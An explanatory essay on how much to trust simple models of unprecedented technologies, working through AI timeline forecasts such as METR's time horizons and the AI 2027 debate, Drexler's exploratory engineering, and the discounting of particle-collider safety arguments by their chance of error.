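# How far to trust simplified models of technologies that have no precedent

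## Why a model of a new technology cannot be tested in advance

A model is a simplified description of a system, usually a few equations, from which a forecaster calculates what the system will do. Weather services, central banks and engineers can usually compare their models' results with what happens next. For a technology unlike any before it, such as an artificial intelligence (AI) that could take over most human work, nobody can make that comparison until the technology exists. Governments and companies have to plan before then, using dates and probabilities from the models. Forecasters, philosophers of science and planners disagree about how much to rely on those numbers.

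A model's structure is the choice of factors to include and the form of the equations that link them. Its parameters are the numbers that someone must put into those equations. For example, a simple model of a savings account multiplies the balance by the same factor every year. That multiplication is the structure, and the deposit and the interest rate are the parameters. Fees, withdrawals and bank failure are omitted considerations, because they can affect the real balance but are not in the model.

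A saver who is unsure whether the interest rate is 2% or 3% can calculate the result for both. Doubt about whether savings grow by a fixed percentage each year, known as model uncertainty, is harder to handle because the alternatives are different equations, not different values of one number. Thompson and Smith (2019) point out in *Escape from model-land* that it is unclear how anyone could assign probabilities to all the equations that might be true.

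Models normally leave things out, often without harm. In *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) ask only that a model be adequate, meaning that it predicts the features of interest as precisely as the question requires. The same model can be adequate for one question and useless for another. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but it predicts the path of an asteroid well enough, though it fails for the orbitals of electrons in an atom. A climate model that gets only the global temperature right may be adequate for a broad question about warming, but not for one about the well-being of future generations, which depends on local temperature and rainfall.

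### What past cases supply

The easiest way to find out whether an omission matters is to compare the model's predictions with what happens. In Thompson and Smith's example, a weather model that produces a forecast every six hours for five years yields about 7,300 forecasts that can be checked against outcomes. Suppose the modellers had left out sea breezes. Their coastal forecasts would repeatedly be too warm on summer afternoons, and the pattern would appear in the record even if nobody on the team had ever thought about sea breezes. Repeated comparisons also show how large the errors usually are, so users know how wide a margin to leave.

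Thompson and Smith call a forecasting task "weather-like" if similar forecasts have been made and checked many times. In a "climate-like" task, there may be only one forecast, or the system may change so much before the next one that the old record no longer applies. One of their examples is physicists' calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the Earth's atmosphere, which could not be checked against a long series of trials.

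Loosely similar past cases can still help. A forecaster may choose a set of them, called a reference class, and use the frequency of some outcome in that set as a starting probability. For advanced AI, the set is hard to choose. Many economists treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through a whole economy, which would put it in a set with electricity and the computer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil places it on a curve of growing complexity that begins shortly after the Big Bang. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes both approaches and argues that disputes over AI's future depend largely on such beliefs about history, and less on the technology itself. Forecasters can't settle the matter by pointing to their track record either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the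 research organisation RAND, found that the field has no set of resolved forecasts with which to calibrate its methods.

Forecasting a new technology also means extrapolating beyond the data. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini note that use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising, though they add that Modis meant the 72% figure as notional. The early years of adoption provided a good deal of information about the speed of growth but very little about the ceiling he was forecasting.

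### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide a scientific argument into its theory, its model and its calculation, any of which can fail. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is a general account of gravity. The model applies that account to the asteroid. Building it requires the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, and a decision about whether their inner structure and the other planets can be ignored. The calculation then uses the model to produce a probability of impact.

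Calculations fail more often than one might hope. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the model was wrong. The bomb's designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because the theory behind it was incomplete. He reasoned from the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat, before physicists knew that radioactive decay generates heat.

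The designers of Castle Bravo knew that the device contained lithium-7 but thought it unimportant, so a sceptical colleague could have asked them to check, whereas no colleague of Kelvin's could have asked about radioactivity. When modellers of a new technology knowingly leave a factor out, someone can list it and estimate the size of its effect, or at least the direction. For factors that nobody has thought of, a forecaster can only make a general allowance, for instance with a formula that Ord and colleagues base on the chance that the whole argument is unsound.

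People could have thought of some omissions but did not. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forecaster recalls overestimating the difference that Covid lockdowns would make between countries, having overlooked that people who read about crowded hospitals would stay home without being told to. The essay also notes that many who followed AI closely did not expect a product like ChatGPT to alert the public and make it so much easier to ask for policy on AI risk. In both cases, forecasters focused on a narrow quantity and forgot that people would react to it.

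### A worked example: the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which many AI forecasts now rely on. A task's length is the time people take to complete it, and an AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length. It then runs the AI six times on each task, fits a curve for the chance of success at each length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

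The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures that tdo (2025) collected in *tdko's Shortform*. Both numbers describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI can work alone. An AI usually finishes a task much faster than a person would.

A very simple model extrapolates this measure to estimate when the horizon will reach ten years of work, or 20,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in 2025, slightly below the 20 minutes of the best models just before GPT-5. The target is 80,000 times the start, so the horizon has to double about 16.3 times. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025 and around 210 days over the longer record,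 or roughly 4.5 and 7 months.

| Time per doubling | Time for 16.3 doublings | Date, counting from spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | about 73 months | 2031 |
| 7 months | about 114 months | 2034 |

The model's structure is the rule that the horizon doubles at fixed intervals, and its parameters are the starting horizon, the target and the doubling time. Doubling the starting horizon brings the date the target is reached forward by one doubling time, which is 4.5 or 7 months, while switching between those two doubling times moves the date by 41 months.

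Errors in measuring the horizon therefore have a limited effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings in this sum. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its own analysis, which lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about a quarter of a doubling, from about 14.5 hours to about 12 (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*).

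The model's structure is harder to test, because measurements cover only the early doublings in its sum. The first six run from 15 minutes to 16 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so it could not reliably measure the other ten. METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but nobody has timed a person on a ten-year task.

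It is unclear what success on a months-long task would mean. A METR article (2026) by one of the original study's main authors notes that all the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration. The article says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need a manager's feedback along the way, because the tasks involve no such exchange with a person.

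The rule of fixed doublings may also fail, and some forecasters expect each doubling to come sooner than the last. Doublings appear to differ in difficulty even within the measured range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The worked example starts within the easier 2-to-30-minute range.

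### What the sum leaves out

The model omits training data, among other things. Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI for success on tasks that a computer can check. This works well for coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). A ten-year project would presumably involve many such choices, and it would take years to learn whether they were right. Useful feedback could therefore become scarce as tasks get longer.

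The calculation also leaves out money. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised figures from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can multiply a small budget item several times, but it cannot keep doing so once that item is a large part of the budget. Regulation could slow growth further, and the calculation doesn't account for a law that delays training or for the public alarm that might produce one.

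Correcting these omissions would make the forecast date later, but correcting others would make it earlier, so a forecaster who knows only that the calculation is incomplete does not know which way to adjust it. One factor left out is that AI now helps to build AI. In November 2026, METR concluded that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration, with some hesitation, to AI's contribution to research, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

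The measure may also fail to capture the job. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI is related to capability but not identical to it. METR compares the horizon to the work of a new hire or an outside contractor, who lacks the background knowledge of experienced staff. The Rundown AI (2026) reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* that agents inside OpenAI finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

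Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success and found that estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI. The ratio is rough because the METR-scale figures are extrapolated from another index. If it is accurate, it adds five doublings, or between 23 and 35 months in the worked example. Naam believes that the gap is widening.

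People who accept that a model has such gaps draw four conclusions about how to use it. Some would use the best model available, gaps included, because a decision made without one rests on unwritten assumptions. Others treat the result as partial evidence, discount it for the chance that the model is wrong, and weigh it with other models and rough judgements. Others take a stricter view, close to that of Thompson and Smith, and give a model no weight until someone has tested it and shown it to be adequate for the question. Planners such as Sarma and colleagues would prepare for a range of futures across many models, without settling on any one model.

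## The case for building an explicit model and using the best one available

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo hold the first of these views and have had to defend it in public. They work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes far more capable than people during 2027, along with a mathematical model of when AI would take over the work of software engineers. Two months later, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) attacked the model's equations and their fit to past data.

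Lifland, answering for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several corrections but maintained that theirs was still the "least bad" model of AI timelines. He gave two reasons for publishing a model with known flaws. First, readers could better judge the claims *AI 2027* made about dates if they could see how the forecasters had reached them. Second, other people could build on a published model or try to replace it. Lifland and Kokotajlo invited critics to do better and said they hoped to surpass their own work every year.

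The exchange gave them some support. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and dropped one argument for accelerating progress after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion. Nobody could have made that correction if Lifland had announced a date without a model.

A harder disagreement concerned factors that nobody has measured. titotal complained that the model had very little empirical validation. Lifland replied that he would like more, but could not get it while also including everything he thought highly relevant. His position is reasonable, because a forecaster who leaves out AI's contribution to AI research for lack of good data is in effect assuming that the contribution is zero, which hardly anyone believes. A rough guess may be closer to the truth, but readers need to be able to see that it is a guess.

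### Intuition as a competing model

titotal wanted strong conceptual justification or empirical validation before anyone based decisions on a model. In the discussion below the critique, Ben West asked which models of AI timelines met that standard, and how people were supposed to decide if none did. Going by intuition, he wrote, has no "privileged epistemic status". It is one more model, which people can compare with *AI 2027* and may find better.

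West used "model" broadly, to mean any reason or argument for expecting one thing over another. Another commenter, JWS, thought this stretched the word too far and said that a bad formal model can be worse than none. Under West's broad definition, the point shows only that we should compare a hunch with the equations, not that the equations are better. An experienced engineer's hunch may well reflect facts that no equation includes. But other people can't inspect a hunch, so they have to rely on the engineer's track record, and forecasters of advanced AI don't have much of one.

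*Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy* similarly argues that models of future technology inevitably shape strategic decisions in long-range planning, and that some of these models are tacit assumptions that little will change. For example, a government that plans its schools for 2045 without mentioning AI is in effect assuming that AI won't change schooling much.

titotal's own advice was to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland largely agreed, but thought the advice hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely the various outcomes are.

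A longer reply to titotal, by a writer who works on AI governance, granted the technical criticisms but defended using flawed models anyway. People who ignore a bad forecast still act on something, often a rule such as "staying in your current job is usually right". That rule works in ordinary times but is less helpful during a technological upheaval. The writer looked for people who had changed their lives because of *AI 2027* and found some who were saving less, putting off having children or moving into AI safety work. These seemed reasonable hedges to the writer, and few would do lasting harm if AI arrived late.

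The argument depends on how the harm from preparing unnecessarily compares with the harm from failing to prepare. Suppose that preparing for early AI costs a government 1 unit and would prevent 10 units of damage if early AI arrived. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of early AI is above 10%. If a model's estimate is 30%, preparing is still worthwhile even if the true chance is half that. If the estimate is 12%, a small error could reverse the decision. A crude model can therefore be adequate for one choice and inadequate for another, even when both depend on the same forecast.

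The writer conceded that false alarms may be the worse mistake in governance, where people who act on a wrong date can lose credibility. But the writer doubted that any single plan suits every date. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years might go straight into state-level policy, while someone who expects it in thirty years would do better to spend a decade building expertise. A compromise could be poor in either case, so even rough evidence about timing is worth having.

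### A model with three parameters

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) offers a much simpler model that shows how this openness works in practice. It estimates when a company will have an Automated Coder, defined as an AI that a leading AI company would keep rather than all its human software engineers. The model relies on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds those engineers up. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, while at 2x they work twice as fast as they would without it. The model assumes that uplift minus one, the part AI adds, doubles at fixed intervals.

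The calculation takes one line:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift at Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x at Automated Coder. The part that AI adds, which is the uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

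Each of the three numbers has a stated source. For present uplift, Kokotajlo had to reconcile conflicting evidence. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4x.

The doubling time also comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The amount above 1x, which is what AI adds, grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or one doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest AI in the comparison, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

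Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration grew over time. If every reported gain were twice the true one, the true gains would be 0.125 and 1.5, which is still a twelvefold rise.

A critic can put a different number into the formula and see how much it matters:

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Doublings needed | Months | Date, counting from August 2026 |
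|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift at Automated Coder 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

The largest disagreement is over present uplift, meaning how much AI helps engineers today. Moving from the low end of METR's study to Anthropic's survey brings the date forward by 31 months, whereas raising the target from 20x to 100x would delay it by only about a year. A sceptic could therefore change the forecast most by disputing present uplift or the doubling time, and researchers could narrow the range by measuring present uplift better. The table changes only one number at a time, though, and someone who distrusts the survey's uplift figure may also distrust its growth rate.

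The group's earlier method gave critics less clear direction. It extrapolated the time horizon, and each forecaster had to choose the horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than Automated Coder. According to titotal, Lifland chose ten years and a colleague chose six weeks. Those horizons differ by a factor of about 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take 28 months at 4.5 months per doubling. By 2026 Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite horizon corresponded to Automated Coder. They kept the time horizon as one of three methods but gave uplift the most weight, the kind of improvement Lifland had promised in 2025.

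Constant doubling is itself an assumption. In the group's full model, uplift grows faster than that as Automated Coder approaches, and the model also allows for changes in computing power and for AI's own contribution to research. A critic who rejects constant doubling has to propose another equation, and no entry in the table would settle which equation is right.

### Whether precise numbers mislead

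A date such as May 2028 looks like the result of a measurement. titotal worried that casual readers would see the graphs in *AI 2027* and mistake the forecast for a rigorous extrapolation of data. Another commenter said that forecasters who choose an equation and then pick parameters that feel right might as well draw the curve by hand.

Lifland answered that the group had called its forecast a "best guess" on the front page of its website and had shown several forecasters' results side by side. One outside team, using the same model with its own parameters, got a median of 2032, while Lifland's group got 2027 or 2028, so readers could see how much the choice of parameters mattered. He also denied that the model merely illustrated what its builders already believed. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, to 2028, in large part because of the modelling.

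He did concede that a graph the group had promoted on social media did not represent the model's typical output, and that the write-up never said prominently how much the model depended on judgement. He hesitated to add a warning because he feared readers would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* sided with the forecasters on method and found that titotal had in several places demanded too close a match with past data.

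Lifland's reply works better for specialists than for the public. Anyone could download the 2025 model, but titotal found almost no equations in the write-up and had to reconstruct them from about 300 lines of code. Probably few of the website's nearly one million visitors did the same. If a model is published so that others can check it, a sum that readers can redo on a calculator is much better than a simulation. The forecasters could also print the range of dates next to the single date, as the table above does.

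### Exploratory engineering

None of this shows that a model of an unprecedented technology is accurate. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who introduced the term nanotechnology in the mid-1980s, developed a method that comes closer to showing this. In an appendix to his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, he called it "theoretical applied science" or "exploratory engineering". Nanotechnology Now describes it as a bridge between science and engineering, in which someone uses the best available science to plan devices engineers might later try to build.

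*Theoretical Applied Science* restricts the method to simple designs with conservative margins, based on mature and well-demonstrated science. It excludes wormholes because the physics is too new, and dramatic improvements in long-range weather forecasting because they would need new scientific theories, not just better engineering. Drexler also confined the method to what is possible. He described its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to the consequences of what people do at particular times, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*.

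Spaceflight is the standard example. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) recounts that engineers in the early 20th century could not build large aerospace vehicles, but they understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. Those who studied the question were confident that multistage rockets burning chemical fuel could reach orbit.

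A short calculation shows why staging helps a rocket reach orbit. The speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass. Reaching orbit takes about 9.5 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, a single-stage rocket must weigh about 24 times as much full as empty, which leaves only 4% of its launch weight for the engines, structure and cargo. If two stages each supply half the speed, each needs a ratio of only 4.9, which leaves about 20% of the rocket's weight at each firing for everything except that stage's fuel.

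The designer can also allow for being wrong. If the exhaust reaches only 2.5 kilometres per second, adding a third stage solves the problem, though the rocket must then be bigger or the cargo smaller. An exploratory engineer has no record of past errors to set the margin by, so leaves a margin far larger than any error that seems likely.

### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler applied the method to factories built from molecular machinery. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had made sweeping claims for such machines. He told Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, that *Nanosystems* had made the more conservative argument that a narrower range of manufacturing systems was feasible in principle. According to a later review by Open Philanthropy, the machines in *Nanosystems* would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, so that the molecules reacted only where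 the designer wanted.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Smalley's original objection was that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, bring molecules together without gripping each atom, and he said his devices wouldn't need to either.

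Smalley took up the comparison, writing that enzymes work in water and so cannot make anything chemically unstable in water. Living things make no steel or silicon crystals. He argued that Drexler's machines would share these limits if they worked in water, and would otherwise require a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and keeping them apart otherwise would prevent most unwanted reactions. He cited transition-state theory, the standard account of reaction rates, to argue that suitably chosen molecules could react reliably about a million times a second. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could choose different conditions or a different product. Smalley told Drexler that he was living in a "pretend world". He accepted that molecules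 would react when a robot arm pushed them together, but expected the wrong reaction most of the time, and thought the list of reliable reactions was bound to be very short.

Drexler and Smalley both accepted the basic physics. They disagreed about whether chemists knew enough about reactions of this kind for the calculations to count as engineering, and whether a designer would have enough alternatives when a reaction didn't work. Those alternatives were Drexler's margin for error, as extra stages were the rocket designer's. Smalley gave general reasons for expecting few alternatives, but did not show that the specific reactions Drexler proposed would fail. Drexler had calculations but no working device. A 2006 US National Academies report did not treat Smalley's objections as decisive, and suggested more experiments.

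Some of Drexler's critics accept part of his case. Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* agrees that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, since living cells are full of them. That supports the general idea but leaves open whether the factories Drexler described would work. His method therefore produced a serious argument that they are possible, but a less conclusive one than the rocket calculation.

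### Why the method gives no dates

Even if Drexler had won his debate with Smalley outright, he would still not have known when the factories would arrive. Senator Al Gore once asked him at a hearing what to expect by 2010 if the field received generous funding. Drexler said that he knew how to calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would progress. He had been less cautious in 1986, when, according to Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), he wrongly predicted that molecular assemblers would exist within 30 years.

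Hanson accepted most of Drexler's physics but pointed out in Overcoming Bias that it was consistent with almost any schedule. Technology might keep growing at its current rate for a few centuries before reaching the limits Drexler had calculated, or it might slow tenfold and take millennia. Hanson's own guess, 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, was that the world had come 10% to 30% of the way to those limits and had one to three centuries to go. He made that estimate by extrapolating past progress, and used Drexler's calculations only for the limits themselves.

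A feasibility argument needs only one design that works, and its author can choose a design with plenty of room for error. Someone forecasting a date has to predict what thousands of researchers, investors and officials will do, and no established law governs that. Wide margins don't help the forecaster much, because which assumption is cautious depends on who is using the forecast. A rocket designer can be cautious by assuming weaker metal and slower exhaust, but a government preparing for AI should worry about an early arrival, while an investor borrowing against future profits should worry about a late one.

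The three-parameter model has less support than the rocket calculation, although both take only a few lines. Physicists had thoroughly tested the laws behind the rocket calculation before anyone reached orbit. The rule that uplift minus one doubles every five months is based on a few surveys and the judgement of forecasters.

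## The case for discounting a model by the chance that it is wrong

A forecaster can use a weakly supported model without fully believing it by estimating how likely the model is to be wrong, deciding what to believe if it is, and adjusting the answer to match. Ord and colleagues worked out this approach for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely, such as a physics experiment that destroys the Earth. An expert's calculated probability for such an event assumes that the argument behind it is sound, but the public needs to know the overall probability, which also covers the possibility that the argument is wrong.

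Call the event X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Either X happens and the argument is sound, or X happens and the argument is unsound. To get the chance of each, multiply the chance that the argument is in that state by the chance of X in that state. The total is the sum of the two:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

Here P(X|A), the chance of X given A, is the number in the expert's report. Suppose it is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at one in a thousand too. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument. The report's own figure adds almost nothing, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times what the expert reported.

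A more precise calculation would not help, because even if the experts lowered their figure to one in a trillion, or declared the catastrophe impossible, the overall probability would still be about one in a million. To lower that probability, they would have to make a flaw in their argument less likely, or find a reason to expect safety even if the argument fails.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so they gathered error rates from other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. An estimate from a statistical model put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions came from honest mistakes. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is presumably higher.

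Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they have strong reasons to be careful. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%. Ord and colleagues concluded that it was not unreasonable to assume a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

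The comparison is loose because a rounding error rarely overturns a paper's conclusion, and a model with correct arithmetic can still omit something crucial, as the Castle Bravo designers' model did. The error rates make it hard to believe that a long argument has less than a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, but we can't use them to calculate that chance for a particular model.

For a closer estimate, Ord and colleagues suggest judging separately how likely the theory, the model and the calculation are to be sound, then multiplying the three probabilities. If a forecaster gives the theory a 99% chance of being adequate, the model a 95% chance if the theory is, and the calculation a 98% chance, the whole argument has about a 92% chance of being sound.

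### The collider safety case

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary atoms. If such matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet with the right properties might absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter.

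Physicists answered with evidence from space, where cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. A 1999 paper, which became a key part of the safety case, estimated how many strangelets those collisions would make, how magnetic fields would slow them and how newly forming stars would absorb them. The paper compared the result with the rate at which stars explode and concluded that the collider's chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 2 in a billion per year.

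The paper took about 30 steps to calculate a risk of 2 in a billion. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, or 1.5 million times the calculated risk. Most errors would not mean disaster, but the possibility of error could still more than double the risk unless the chance of disaster given an error were below 1 in 1.5 million. The paper contained no argument that it was.

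In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such collisions destroyed nearly every planet, anyone able to ask the question would be living on one that survived. They allowed for this by using a model of when planets formed, and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

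The corrected figure was lower than the original. The experts had overlooked a real gap in their argument but were still, as far as anyone can tell, right about the danger. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' claim about how often such arguments contain flaws. It also suggests that a conclusion may well still hold after someone finds a flaw in the argument for it, although one case can't show how often this happens.

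The argument that the Large Hadron Collider, which opened near Geneva in 2008, was safe changed several times, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, concluded in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

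In 2007, a magnet for the same project exploded during a test because its designers had overlooked what the director of the laboratory that built it called a "very simple balance of forces". No one caught the error in four engineering reviews.

### Several arguments for the same conclusion

CERN's new work led to a 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which Ord and colleagues praised for its structure. The two physicists first argued, from several different theories, that any black hole would decay almost instantly. In case that was wrong, they asked how a collider's black holes could be dangerous when those made by cosmic rays had evidently done no harm. They could be dangerous only if black holes lost their electric charge quickly, and current physics suggests that they could not do so without also decaying.

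In case that was wrong too, Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a stable, uncharged black hole would grow. In some scenarios, it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to swallow the planet. In the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Disaster would require all three arguments to fail. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail only once in a million times. If the failure of one argument raised the chance that the next would fail to 1 in 10, all three would fail once in 10,000 times. That is a hundred times worse, but still a hundred times better than relying on one argument. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

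How independent the arguments are depends partly on who makes them. All five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division, according to Johnson, and one leading CERN theorist later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". People who expect the same answer may well overlook the same mistakes. Ord and colleagues recommend having separate groups repeat the work and assigning one team to argue that the danger is real.

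Even with three arguments, Ord and colleagues wanted more analysis before the collider started. Suppose the public would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the second chance would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no grounds for that much confidence. The collider has since run without destroying the Earth, but this is weak evidence against their view, because a one in ten thousand risk of disaster would almost always end without one.

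### Middling probabilities

Doubt about a model raises its estimate when the model gives a probability of one in a billion, because almost any other estimate is higher, and lowers it when the model gives a near-certainty. Models of when advanced AI will arrive often give probabilities between these extremes, where Ord and colleagues accept that doubt could move the estimate either way. The adjustment equals the chance that the model fails, multiplied by the gap between the model's probability and the one the forecaster would give if the model failed.

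Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, made such an adjustment in the group's August 2026 update. With his parameters, the group's full model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Lifland and colleagues report that he found these figures too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. He cited rough input data and unknown factors, which would probably cause delay, but also higher spending on computing power, which could bring the date forward.

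Halstead didn't use the formula. The table shows three illustrative sets of numbers that would give the same result, counting "nearly 90%" as 90%.

| Chance that the model is sound | Fallback for 2030 | Fallback for 2035 | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3% | 23% | 60% and 80% |
| 75% | 30% | 50% | 60% and 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 60% and 80% |

With a 75% weight on the model, for example, the 2030 figure is 0.75 × 70% plus 0.25 × 30%, or 60%. A forecaster who mostly trusts the model but would otherwise expect a long wait can end up with the same numbers as one who gives it a 50% weight and would otherwise expect a fairly short wait. Their forecasts would differ if the model failed, so forecasters who publish an adjustment should also publish their fallback, the forecast they would make without the model. With these figures, the weight on the model cannot be above about 86%,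 because the fallback for 2030 would then have to be less than zero.

The adjustment changed the late dates much more than the early ones. Halstead's final forecast did not reach 90% until January 2050, about 15 years later than the model's. A government that wants to know whether AI might arrive soon could almost ignore the difference, but it would matter to a pension fund, which plans decades ahead.

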